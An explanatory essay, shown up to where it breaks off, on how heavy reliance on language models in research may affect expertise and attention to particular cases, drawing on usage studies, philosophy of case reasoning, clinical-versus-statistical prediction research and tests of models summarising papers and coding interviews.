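# Over-reliance on generative AI in research and its effects on expertise and attention to particular cases

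## What researchers hand to language models and what expertise consists of

Over-reliance on generative AI in research means accepting a system's output, or leaving a decision to it, when the system is not reliable enough at that task to justify it. These systems are mostly language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Researchers use them to read papers, write code, analyse data, interpret interviews and draft articles, and by their own account this saves them much time. A discipline, however, depends on members who can do its work, judge one another's, and notice when the person, text or specimen in front of them does not fit the usual pattern. If those abilities come from doing the work, delegating it could weaken them even when the output is good.

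### One project, stage by stage

Suppose a doctoral student in public health wants to know why many patients stop taking a blood-pressure drug within a year. The student has pharmacy records for several thousand patients and recorded interviews with forty of them.

The project starts with choosing an exact question. A model can suggest twenty in a minute, guess how feasible each one is, and note who has already tried it. Without that help, the student might have spent some months on a question that turned out to be dull or unanswerable, and would have learned to judge better which questions are worth pursuing. Help at this stage is also hard to see afterwards. Trattner (2026) points out in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that journals ask authors to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped.

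Researchers also use language models to search and summarize the literature. *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), draws on 258,935 queries that researchers sent to the institute's research assistant, Asta, between February and August 2025. Requests for a written report averaged 37 words, against about five for an ordinary search in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. Some users pasted in a form with more than fifteen blank fields for the tool to fill from published papers. Others pasted in part of their own manuscript and asked for citations to add. More than half of the users who requested reports returned to old ones, so they seem to use the reports partly in place of their own notes.

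With such a tool, the student could by lunchtime have a review of the research on stopping medication. But a student who reads the papers slowly also learns whose results tend to hold up and which measures researchers in the field have stopped trusting without announcing it. In August 2026, The Scientist reported on three scientists' experience with Claude Science, Anthropic's research app. One of them, Lecoq, only partly succeeded in getting the app to weigh the quality of each paper as well as count the papers for and against an idea.

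For the pharmacy records the student needs a survival model, a statistical method for the time until some event, here the last refill. A language model can choose the method, write the code, run it and fix the bugs. Students who do this themselves make mistakes, and the mistakes teach them what the method assumes. Raw records teach things too. Someone scrolling through them may notice that ninety patients "stopped" on the same Tuesday, and find out that a pharmacy closed that day. A current model may well flag the same cluster. But the student who found it by hand will probably look for closed pharmacies in every dataset from then on. (In laboratory sciences this stage has changed less. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes heavy use of AI by researchers and much less help at the bench.)

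The next step is to analyze the interviews. Social scientists label passages so that they can compare them, which they call coding. A model can code forty transcripts in minutes, group the labels into themes and propose what the themes mean. Suppose one patient says "I felt fine". The patient may have had no symptoms and seen no reason to go on, or may have been unable to afford the refill and not wanted to tell a stranger. Choosing between those readings is interpretation, which means deciding what a piece of evidence means in its context, and it draws on what the student knows about this particular patient.

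Finally, the model drafts the article. Many people discover a gap in an argument only when they try to write the paragraph connecting two results, and a fluent draft can hide that gap before anyone has examined it.

Lin and Sohail (2026) write in *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* that scientists develop competence through synthesis, experimental design and writing, and that generative AI simulates these tasks. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) similarly observe in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* that each task in a doctorate produces a result and also trains the person who does it, much as in an apprenticeship.

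Concerns about over-reliance apply even when the models do the work well. By late 2026 the leading models run as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps and using other software. They search and summarise literatures, write and debug analysis code and build simulations, and in mathematics they have proved conjectures that had stood open for decades. OpenAI lists data analysis, scientific modelling, the comparison of hypotheses, plans for experiments, grant applications and manuscripts among the jobs its tools do for researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that brings together the software packages researchers commonly use and produces files that others can audit. The models still make errors, and somebody still has to run the physical experiments, but the claim that they cannot do statistics or follow a long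 chain of reasoning is some years out of date. An experiment with a 2023 model is therefore poor evidence about what a current model gets wrong, though it can still be good evidence about how people behave when a machine helps them.

### Delegation, expertise and over-reliance

Delegation means giving a research task, or part of one, to a model, and it covers quite different habits. *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning*, a 2026 study of doctoral students, distinguishes four patterns by how much thinking the students handed over and how closely they monitored and reworked the output. In "scaffolded inquiry", students use a model to get into difficult material. In "reconstructive agency", they critically rebuild the model's output and stay accountable for the result. The other two patterns are "modular production" and "substitutive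 completion". Knowing that the public-health student "used AI for the literature review" is therefore not enough to tell which pattern the student followed.

Disciplinary expertise is the knowledge, skills and trained perception that let members of a field do its work and judge the work of others. A professor who no longer runs experiments still draws on the experience of having run them when refereeing papers, examining theses and deciding whom to hire.

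Much of expertise is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face without being able to say how. An experienced interviewer can tell when a pause means the question has hurt someone, but could not write down a rule for recognising it.

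Tacit knowledge used to look like a barrier to automation, because programmers can't code a rule that nobody can state. The economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox in 2014. Language models get round part of it by learning patterns from examples, without anyone writing out the rule. The fact that some expertise is tacit therefore doesn't prove that machines will fail at it. Tacit knowledge matters here because people acquire it by practising, and reading a correct answer is not the same practice as working one out.

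*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in treating over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it has over-relied. Trust is a state of mind and only loosely tied to reliance. Someone can trust a model a great deal and still check its answer, or distrust it and accept the answer to meet a deadline. The opposite failure is under-reliance, where a person ignores good advice and loses the benefit.

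Arguments about AI and expertise often treat three effects as one: better output with AI, lower skill without it, and poorer judgement of what it produces. A student may write a better chapter with a model's help than alone. The chapter's grade does not measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task when the AI system is not available, such as whether the student could analyse a second dataset without the model. Judgement of the output concerns whether the student would notice an error, for example if the model had counted ninety patients as giving up their pills when their pharmacy had closed. To test this, an experimenter has to plant errors in the output and see who notices them.

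These effects can occur separately. A senior statistician who has lost no skill may still approve a wrong figure because the previous fifty were right (automation complacency). A beginner may check every line carefully and miss the error because they don't know enough to recognise it. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a related distinction between over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, and over-dependence, a lasting habit of letting the system do what one could do without it. In their account, each can contribute to the other, but either can arise alone.

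By definition, over-reliance depends on how reliable the model is. As models improve, relying on them to the same degree may therefore stop counting as over-reliance, but it will still affect skill. A student who hands every statistical decision to a model that never errs learns no statistics, even though this is not over-reliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that losing speed at mental arithmetic through calculator use is less of a concern, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They give two reasons why language models are different. First, the models are not yet reliably correct across the areas where people use them, though this reason weakens as models improve. Second, people need the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning and judgement, to evaluate information in general, including a model's output. The second reason is stronger because it does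 not depend on how often models make mistakes.

### How researchers use the models

Many people already use language models for research. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimated that about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing number of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying output, and a shift toward safer questions.

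*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is the closest look at what scientists ask language models for. OpenAI published it in November. Shan works at OpenAI, Chatterji is at Duke University and OpenAI, and Liao, at Berkeley, is a paid OpenAI contractor. They analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan that gave academics OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at launch. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, with shares of 28% and 27% according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study.

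According to the same summary, the scientist brought a specific question and asked for help with it in about 35% of the messages on developing ideas. In 36% the scientist asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea, and in 23% asked it to propose the research question.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, meaning that they asked the model to clarify, check or revise what it had produced. They followed up most often on writing, at 38%. These rates do not show how much of the output scientists checked, because a scientist who opens the cited paper or reruns the code leaves no trace in the chat, while a request to make a paragraph shorter counts as follow-up. Liao and colleagues' comparison of requests within the same kind of task is more informative. Scientists followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which is roughly the pattern one would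 hope for, although harder requests may also just produce worse first answers.

A survey of 251 participants accompanied the message data. Just over 45% named the time it takes to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common complaint. Participants also estimated that coding without AI would take them nearly three times as long. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates because he thinks people judge their own productivity badly, and AI enthusiasts worse than most. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports this objection and others from *Nature*'s coverage. The participants already wanted to use AI, and an automatic tool classified the messages to protect privacy, so no human could verify the labels. More than a quarter of the scientists had used AI to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. If that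 figure is right, researchers are also using AI for a part of their expertise, judging other people's work.

The study covers seven fields, from biology to physics, none of them in the social sciences or humanities. It is at best indirect evidence for disciplines that depend on interpreting texts and interviews.

In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economics team did a comparable study of the company's own product, covering about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), its main finding is that scientists mostly give the model work it is already good at, rather than what they consider their hardest problems. This is reassuring about over-reliance but less so about skill, because the tasks a model does well are often the routine ones on which beginners used to practise.

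Angelini and Lyrvall studied researchers' comfort with AI, rather than their use of it, through a survey that *Nature*'s publisher ran in May and June 2025. The 3,785 respondents were PhD students in science, engineering, mathematics, medicine and health, from 107 countries. They rated their comfort with AI for five research tasks; 52% were comfortable using it to summarise literature and 31% to write a research article. Angelini and Lyrvall then applied latent class analysis, a method that assumes a sample is a mixture of hidden types and infers each type's characteristics from the answers. They identified four types.

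| Profile | Share of respondents | Comfortable with AI for summarising literature | Comfortable with AI for writing an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | 60% | 33% |
| Status quo | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| All-purpose | 16% | 94% | 77% |
| Undecided | 7% | 29% | 21% |

The "undecided" group mostly answered "don't know". Students early in the doctorate did not differ detectably from those further on. The more often students used AI, the less likely they were to belong to the "status quo" group. The respondents chose to take part, so the shares describe them and not doctoral students in general. They answered more than a year ago, about the tools of mid-2025. People may also be comfortable with a tool simply because they are used to it.

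The largest group of students is fairly willing to hand over the tracking and summarising of literature, but more reluctant to hand over writing, data analysis and experimental design. Angelini and Lyrvall tentatively suggest that students may see literature work as support, and the other tasks as closer to their own contribution and to developing expertise. If the concern is learning, this is an odd place to draw the line, because reading is how newcomers learn whose results to believe.

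Some researchers consider learning when deciding what to hand to AI. Ai2 staff interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. An early-career biologist described deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person producing it learned nothing.

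## How an expert attends to a particular case

A textbook could give the public-health student both readings of "I felt fine", no symptoms or no money for the refill, but the student would still have to work out which one fits this patient. Another rule might help, such as that people who change the subject when money comes up are often short of it. But then the student has to judge whether this patient changed the subject or had finished talking. No number of rules removes the need to judge whether a rule applies to the case.

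A particular case here means a single person, event, text, site or specimen that a researcher studies both for what is specific to it and as an example of its type.

### Rules and the cases they cover

Aristotle discusses this problem in *Nicomachean Ethics*. Someone who asks which medicines to take, and is told to take whatever the medical art prescribes, has heard something true but still doesn't know which ones to take. Someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. A person can go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by not knowing that the water in this cup is heavy.

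Aristotle calls good judgement about what to do practical wisdom (*phronesis*). It needs general knowledge and also something closer to perception, which he compares to seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle. He observes that young people can be excellent at geometry, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because particulars become familiar only through experience, which takes time. He therefore advises listening even to the unproved opinions of older people, since "experience has given them an eye".

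Aristotle separated practical wisdom, which concerns how to act, from science, which he thought deals with what is universal and necessary. That leaves it unclear how anyone could do research on an individual. In *If p, then what?*, the historian of science John Forrester (1996) argued that people do it all the time. The philosopher Ian Hacking had listed six styles of scientific reasoning, including deduction, experiment and statistics, and Forrester proposed a seventh, reasoning in cases, which he found in law, medicine and psychoanalysis. A lawyer notices that a new dispute resembles an old one, works out what rule the old decision contained, and applies that rule to the new dispute. John Stuart Mill thought that ordinary people often skip the middle step. Forrester quotes Mill's example of a village woman who treats a neighbour's child by remembering what worked for her own Lucy.

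It is hard to know which resemblances between cases matter. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a lawyer leaves out the fact that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the court will decide the same way regardless. Forrester doubts that this always holds, since a turban or an expensive hat might well affect a jury. No rule determines in advance which details are irrelevant, and two experts can disagree about it. Forrester's own example is the argument over American intervention in Bosnia, which was largely about whether Bosnia was like Vietnam or like Europe in 1941. The economic historian Mary Morgan (2019), in *If p?*, extended his account from single cases to runs of cases and comparisons between them.

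### Saying what happened

Before asking which rule applies, a researcher has to say what the case is. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy copies the wink to make fun of it. A camera would record the same movement each time. A "thin description" covers only the movement, while a "thick description" also covers what the boy was doing. To give a thick description, the observer must know that this group uses winking as a signal, who was watching, and what had happened before.

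Geertz adds a story that an informant in Morocco told him in 1968, about events in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen could claim several times the value of his goods. He set out with an allied sheikh and some armed men, seized the flock of the raiders' tribe, and negotiated damages of five hundred sheep. The French, who had recently arrived, had banned such pacts. Cohen and the tribes saw the sheep as payment of a debt, but when he came home with them, the French officers thought he was on suspiciously good terms with rebels. They took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

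Geertz tests a description by whether it distinguishes winks from twitches, and real winks from mimicked ones. He warns against judging it by its coherence, because nothing, he says, is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. The warning is useful for any fluent interpretation, whether from a person or a machine. But Geertz offers no firm procedure as an alternative. He calls the task "appraisal" rather than verification, and a sceptic may fairly ask how a reader who has never been to Morocco can appraise an account of it.

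### Clues and exceptions

An expert can test an interpretation of a case against small details. The historian Carlo Ginzburg traced this way of reasoning in *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (1980, translated by Anna Davin). In the 1870s Giovanni Morelli proposed identifying the painter of an unsigned picture by details such as ear lobes and fingernails, which each painter did habitually and copyists neglected. Copyists imitated a painter's famous features, such as the smiles of Leonardo's women. In Dresden Morelli identified a supposed copy of a lost Titian as an original by Giorgione. Hunters reading tracks and doctors reading symptoms also use details a layman would ignore to infer something they cannot observe.

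Ginzburg contrasts this with the science that followed Galileo, which relies on measurement and repetition and therefore has to set aside what is unique. When a calf with two heads was born near Rome in 1625, naturalists dissected it to learn what was normal for the species, not what was particular to that calf. Historians and doctors also use general classes, but they use them to understand one event or one patient, and Ginzburg accepts that chance always plays some part in their results. He also thinks that nobody becomes a diagnostician just by applying rules. Still, Morelli's books contain pages of typical ears, sorted by painter. Once somebody has realised that ears matter, a good part of the expert's skill can be recorded in a table.

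Ginzburg's own first discovery went the other way, from a rule to an exception. He described it in a 2026 interview, *Carlo Ginzburg in Conversation with Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino*. As a left-wing student he suspected that witchcraft had been an elementary form of class struggle. In the archive at Modena he found the trial of a peasant, Chiara Signorini, on a charge of bewitching the mistress who had driven her off her farm. It fitted perfectly, and he was disappointed, because a hypothesis that found support so quickly could not be very interesting. Then he read her answer to the inquisitor's question about why she had done it. The Madonna had appeared and told her to, beautiful and ruddy-cheeked. Neither the inquisitor nor Ginzburg had expected that. It came from a peasant religion for which his hypothesis had no place. He now says that if the documents contain nothing unexpected,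 something is wrong with the research. (Asked about AI, he professed complete ignorance of the subject but thought it might come to help with such work, provided it still lets scholars be taken by surprise.)

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies planning and large projects, argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that a single case can refute a universal claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. A well-chosen case can also support a general claim. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains. Instead of sampling many workplaces, the clinic picked one that followed all the safety rules. If workers there had brain damage, workers in dirtier workplaces probably did too.

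But this inference assumes that nothing else at the model workplace was harming people. And if the clinic had found no damage there, it would have learned little about dirtier workplaces. A single case also cannot show how common something is. Signorini's trial counts against the idea that witchcraft was only class struggle, but it does not show how many peasants saw Madonnas.

### A crack in a dam

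In a discussion that *Guangming Daily* published in October 2026, Luo Tao, an engineer at Northwest A&F University in China, described graduate students who ask a language model for promising topics before they propose a thesis. The suggestions look impressive, but on a closer reading most of them recombine existing work. Luo's team studies rock-filled concrete, which builders make by piling up large rocks and letting fluid concrete run into the gaps. The valuable questions in this field often start on site, with an odd crack or a set of readings that makes no sense, and Luo thinks people catch these only by looking repeatedly. This is one supervisor's testimony, without a count of good and bad topics, but it is easy to see how such a crack could lead to a research question.

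Suppose an engineer inspects a concrete dam in April. Concrete warms as it sets, then shrinks as it cools, so the walls have many cracks, most of them harmless. They also have stains, moss and old repairs. The engineer first has to see which of these features matter. One crack has a damp patch beneath it, though it has not rained for a week, and the neighbouring blocks, poured in the same month, have no similar crack.

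Then a measurement doesn't fit the explanation. A crack that opens because concrete shrinks in the cold should narrow as the weather warms, but the gauge across this one shows it as wide in April as in January. The easy response is to assume the gauge is wrong, and often it is.

The engineer who doesn't stop there asks what else could explain it. In Luo's account, an engineer on a freezing dam wonders why the crack is in this particular place. Grit may be holding it open, or the foundation may have moved. Or the concrete may never have filled a gap between the rocks behind this spot. Water would then collect in the hole, freeze, and force the crack a little wider each winter. These explanations predict different things. Measuring the crack by hand checks the gauge. A moving foundation would probably affect the neighbouring blocks as well. A hollow place sounds different under a hammer, and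 a drilled core would show whether there is a hole.

If the core does contain a hole, the engineer has to revise the inspection form's category of shrinkage crack, because the wall has frost damage that began inside it. The engineer can then investigate how ice damages a material with unfilled gaps between its rocks. The usual laboratory test would have been unlikely to lead the engineer to this question, because it freezes and thaws specimens about ten centimetres across, smaller than the rocks in rock-filled concrete. Luo makes the general point from a survey along the route between China and Nepal, where frost damage was far more complex than in indoor tests. Temperature, moisture and ice interacted there in ways that no single model fully reproduces.

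Suppose a language model, or a colleague in another city, receives only the inspector's written summary: surface crack, 0.3 millimetres wide, gauge reading doubtful, no action needed. Every word may be accurate. But the summary omits the damp patch because the form has no box for it, and the undamaged blocks on either side because inspectors seldom record the absence of cracks. It doesn't mention the hollow sound because nobody had yet had a reason to tap. It also gives "gauge reading doubtful" in place of the one surprising number. The person who wrote the summary chose what to include before anyone knew which details mattered.

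A human reading that summary would be no better placed than a model. A model that had photographs of every block and ten years of raw gauge data might find the crack before a tired engineer did, and gauges detect movements too small to see. Zhang Zhengde, a physicist who took part in the same *Guangming Daily* discussion, welcomes the pressure that AI puts on scientists to turn their unstated experience into models, rules and constraints. This has real benefits. Once someone has found the hole, "tap the wall beneath damp cracks" can go on the form for every later inspector to use. Luo's worry still applies to the next oddity, which the form won't cover.

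### How the eye develops

Another participant, the metrologist Miao Dongjing, suspects that people who habitually accept AI output lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, gave the best-known account of how people acquire such a sense. They set it out in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and again in *Mind over Machine* (1986), with driving as one of their examples.

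A novice driver follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner has met enough real situations to use features that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver notices an overwhelming amount and has to pick a goal and decide what matters for it. A proficient driver coming into a wet bend feels that the car is going too fast, then thinks about whether to brake. An expert eases off the pedal without stopping to think.

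Learners build up a stock of cases with known results as they move from stage to stage. After enough wet bends, a driver can tell apart situations that a rule would treat alike. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, described scientific training similarly. In Forrester's summary, students learn physics less from the principles at the front of a textbook chapter than from the problems at the back, which they practise until they can turn a new problem into a version of one they have already solved. Flyvbjerg relies on the Dreyfus account when he argues that experts work from close knowledge of thousands of concrete cases. On this account, delegation has a definite drawback, at least in principle, because someone who receives only conclusions adds fewer cases to their stock.

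The Dreyfus stages mostly describe how skill feels from the inside, and critics object that experts calculate and search more than the brothers allow. Someone who instantly sees a new situation as similar to many old ones can also easily miss what is different about it. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. Twenty of them failed to report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those had looked straight at it. The Dreyfuses did expect experts to question their first impression when there is time, but fluency alone does not produce that habit.

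Experience also has to be of the right kind. Daniel Kahneman, a long-standing critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied it for years with some admiration, tried to settle their differences in a 2009 paper. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and people have the chance to learn them, which requires prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players often have both, but long-range political forecasters don't, and they can grow more confident for decades without becoming more accurate.

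### When a formula does better

The strongest evidence against expert judgement began with Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising psychotherapist. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers all the information and reaches a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table fixed beforehand turns the same sort of information into a prediction. In one study he reviewed, by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted new university students' grades from test scores, school records and an interview with each student. A formula that used only school rank and an aptitude score did at least as well. Meehl found 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one counted, and the statistical method did about as well or better in all but one.

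Later research largely supported him. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies, most of them from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Longer experience did not remove the experts' disadvantage. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which challenges the view that meeting the person reveals the particular case.

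Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to the decisions of each of 29 clinicians, who had all diagnosed the same 861 patients from a personality test. The formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because they applied each clinician's policy consistently, so much of what feels like sensitivity to the individual is apparently random error.

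Meehl did allow for exceptions, and gave a now-famous example. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula. It had no term for broken legs because they are rare, and there may have been none among the hundreds of people whose behaviour it was based on.

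This concedes that an expert can know something decisive that the formula leaves out, and that no formula can list every such thing in advance. The concession is narrow, though. A broken leg is a plain fact on which any two observers would agree, and everyone understands why it keeps people at home. An impression that the professor seems a bit withdrawn this week has neither property. Meehl's question to the clinician who says "this one is different" was why anybody should care, unless the clinician's exceptions turn out to be right more often than the formula. In general they do not. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many broken legs, and spoil more correct predictions than they repair. (A language model differs from a formula in that someone can simply tell it about the leg.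 How well models then handle the unusual fact is a matter for tests.)

This carries over almost completely to research tasks that involve predicting the same well-defined outcome many times. If the public-health student wants to know which patients are likely to stop collecting their pills, a simple formula will probably be more accurate than an experienced nurse's hunches, and the student should use it.

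But all of Meehl's comparisons start after somebody has decided what to predict and has recorded it correctly. The ninety patients who "stopped" on the day their pharmacy closed would go into the formula as ninety people who gave up treatment, and the formula's accuracy would be judged against that mistake. The closure is a legitimate broken leg because anyone can check it. With Signorini's Madonna and the hole in the dam, too, an observer found a fact that others could inspect and that changed what kind of case it was. The prediction studies don't test the ability to notice such facts, so they are not evidence for or against it.

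Interpreting "I felt fine" is harder to defend. No result a year later shows the student which reading was right, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the student could do hundreds of interviews and mainly become more confident. Meehl's comparison is also hard to run on such a remark, because there is no agreed outcome on which to score the student or a formula. The student can sometimes get a little feedback by going back to ask the patient what the refill cost.

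## What language models do with unusual cases and local meaning

If the public-health student asks a current language model what "I felt fine" might mean, it will probably offer both readings, that the speaker had no symptoms or that they had no money. But a student with forty transcripts is more likely to ask for one label per passage, and there are reasons to expect the model to choose the usual one.

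### Why a model may favour the typical reading

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. For each token, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. It then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, to which common patterns contribute most. Suppose that of every 100 patients who say "I felt fine", 95 had no symptoms and five could not pay for the refill. Without other information, the model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning the two readings probabilities of 95% and 5%.

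Those probabilities are correct, but the results are distorted when the student wants a single label and the model gives the more likely one every time. It then labels 95 patients in 100 correctly, but the results show no patients who could not pay.

However, the probabilities depend on everything in the model's input, so a lost job mentioned two pages earlier can make a generally rare reading the obvious one. Current models can take in many transcripts at once, whereas researchers using 2023 models often had to enter one passage at a time. The student can also ask for every plausible reading, with the evidence for each. Better models and fuller context should therefore remove much of the pull toward common readings.

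After this first training, developers have people compare the model's answers and tune it towards the kind those people prefer. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, suggest that these raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones, which would teach a model to leave out qualifications, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, developers could correct the problem by changing what they reward.

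Better training can't supply a fact that is missing from the input. Sometimes the fact exists elsewhere. If the typist left a long pause out of the interview transcript, the researcher can give the model the recording too, and an analyst who did the interviews may remember the pause. But if nobody has tapped the wall of the dam, a good model can at most suggest doing so, and somebody has to go back and tap it.

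### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

Summaries make it easy to check whether a model tends to generalise, because a researcher can compare each one with its source. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

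One of their examples is a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a statement that the drug is an effective and safe option for such patients. A doctor deciding whether the trial applies to a particular fifteen-year-old would want to know the dose and duration, which this statement omits.

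Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one, for the six models tested in March 2025. The accuracy request was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
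| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions, and nobody has a good explanation. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, was set to zero rather than a common higher setting. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for this work. Their recommendation is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of broad conclusions, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.064).

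People exaggerate findings too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. This comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but no Claude model. The experts were also writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralized more than the models did.

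The measure is also rather strict. It counts a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader version. Scientists often write this way themselves. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 contained a broad conclusion, so a model trained on scientific prose has had many examples to learn from. In *Generics in science communication*, a later paper, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn that unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" invite overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences interpret them differently.

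All of these models are now old, and the large differences between them suggest that the problem comes from how developers train particular models. A late-2026 model may or may not have it. A researcher can easily check by having the model summarise twenty papers they know well and seeing whether the summaries keep the doses, dates and samples.

### Coding interviews and documents

How well a language model does at qualitative coding, which involves labelling passages by what they are about, seems to depend on how much of the answer is in the words. In *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, Wen, Clough and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on project evaluations from Tearfund, a British Christian charity. They measured its agreement with human coders by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.91 and 0.95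 for whether a passage described a good or a bad effect, between 0.61 and 0.65 for which theme it belonged to, and about zero for whether it contained evidence that the charity's work had made a difference. (Kappa can also be near zero when almost every passage gets the same label, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o's labels were random.) The themes GPT-4o proposed itself were close in meaning to the staff's but tended to be broad, and people had to refine them.

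Laurah Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, looked more closely at the errors. They used a one-hour discussion among four medical students about software that simulates patients. Three human coders, also medical students, agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o first generated 137 codes of its own. Two of the human coders judged that 43 of these matched the human codes, 36 were reasonable alternatives, and 58 had no support in the text or made no sense. GPT-4o missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about clinical skills and how the software differed from a real clinic.

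Next, GPT-4o applied the human codes to the students' 48 turns of speech, making 2,352 separate decisions. In 28 decisions, it failed to apply a code that the humans had applied, which Turner and colleagues call a miss. In 57, it applied a code that the humans had not, which Turner and colleagues call a misfire.

Some misses came from reading a remark in isolation. One student complained that the simulated patient had ended the conversation while she was explaining her diagnosis, then added in her next turn that she had only been telling him he was having a heart attack. GPT-4o missed that she was still making the same complaint, which the humans recognised. Missing input does not fully explain such errors, because Turner and colleagues still found them after adding the neighbouring turns. GPT-4o also missed obvious cases, such as failing to apply the code "history taking" to a remark that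 contained the words "history-taking".

GPT-4o's errors included mistaking what students wanted for what they had experienced. It coded one student's suggestion to add check boxes for parts of the patient's history as practice in synthesizing information, although the check boxes did not exist.

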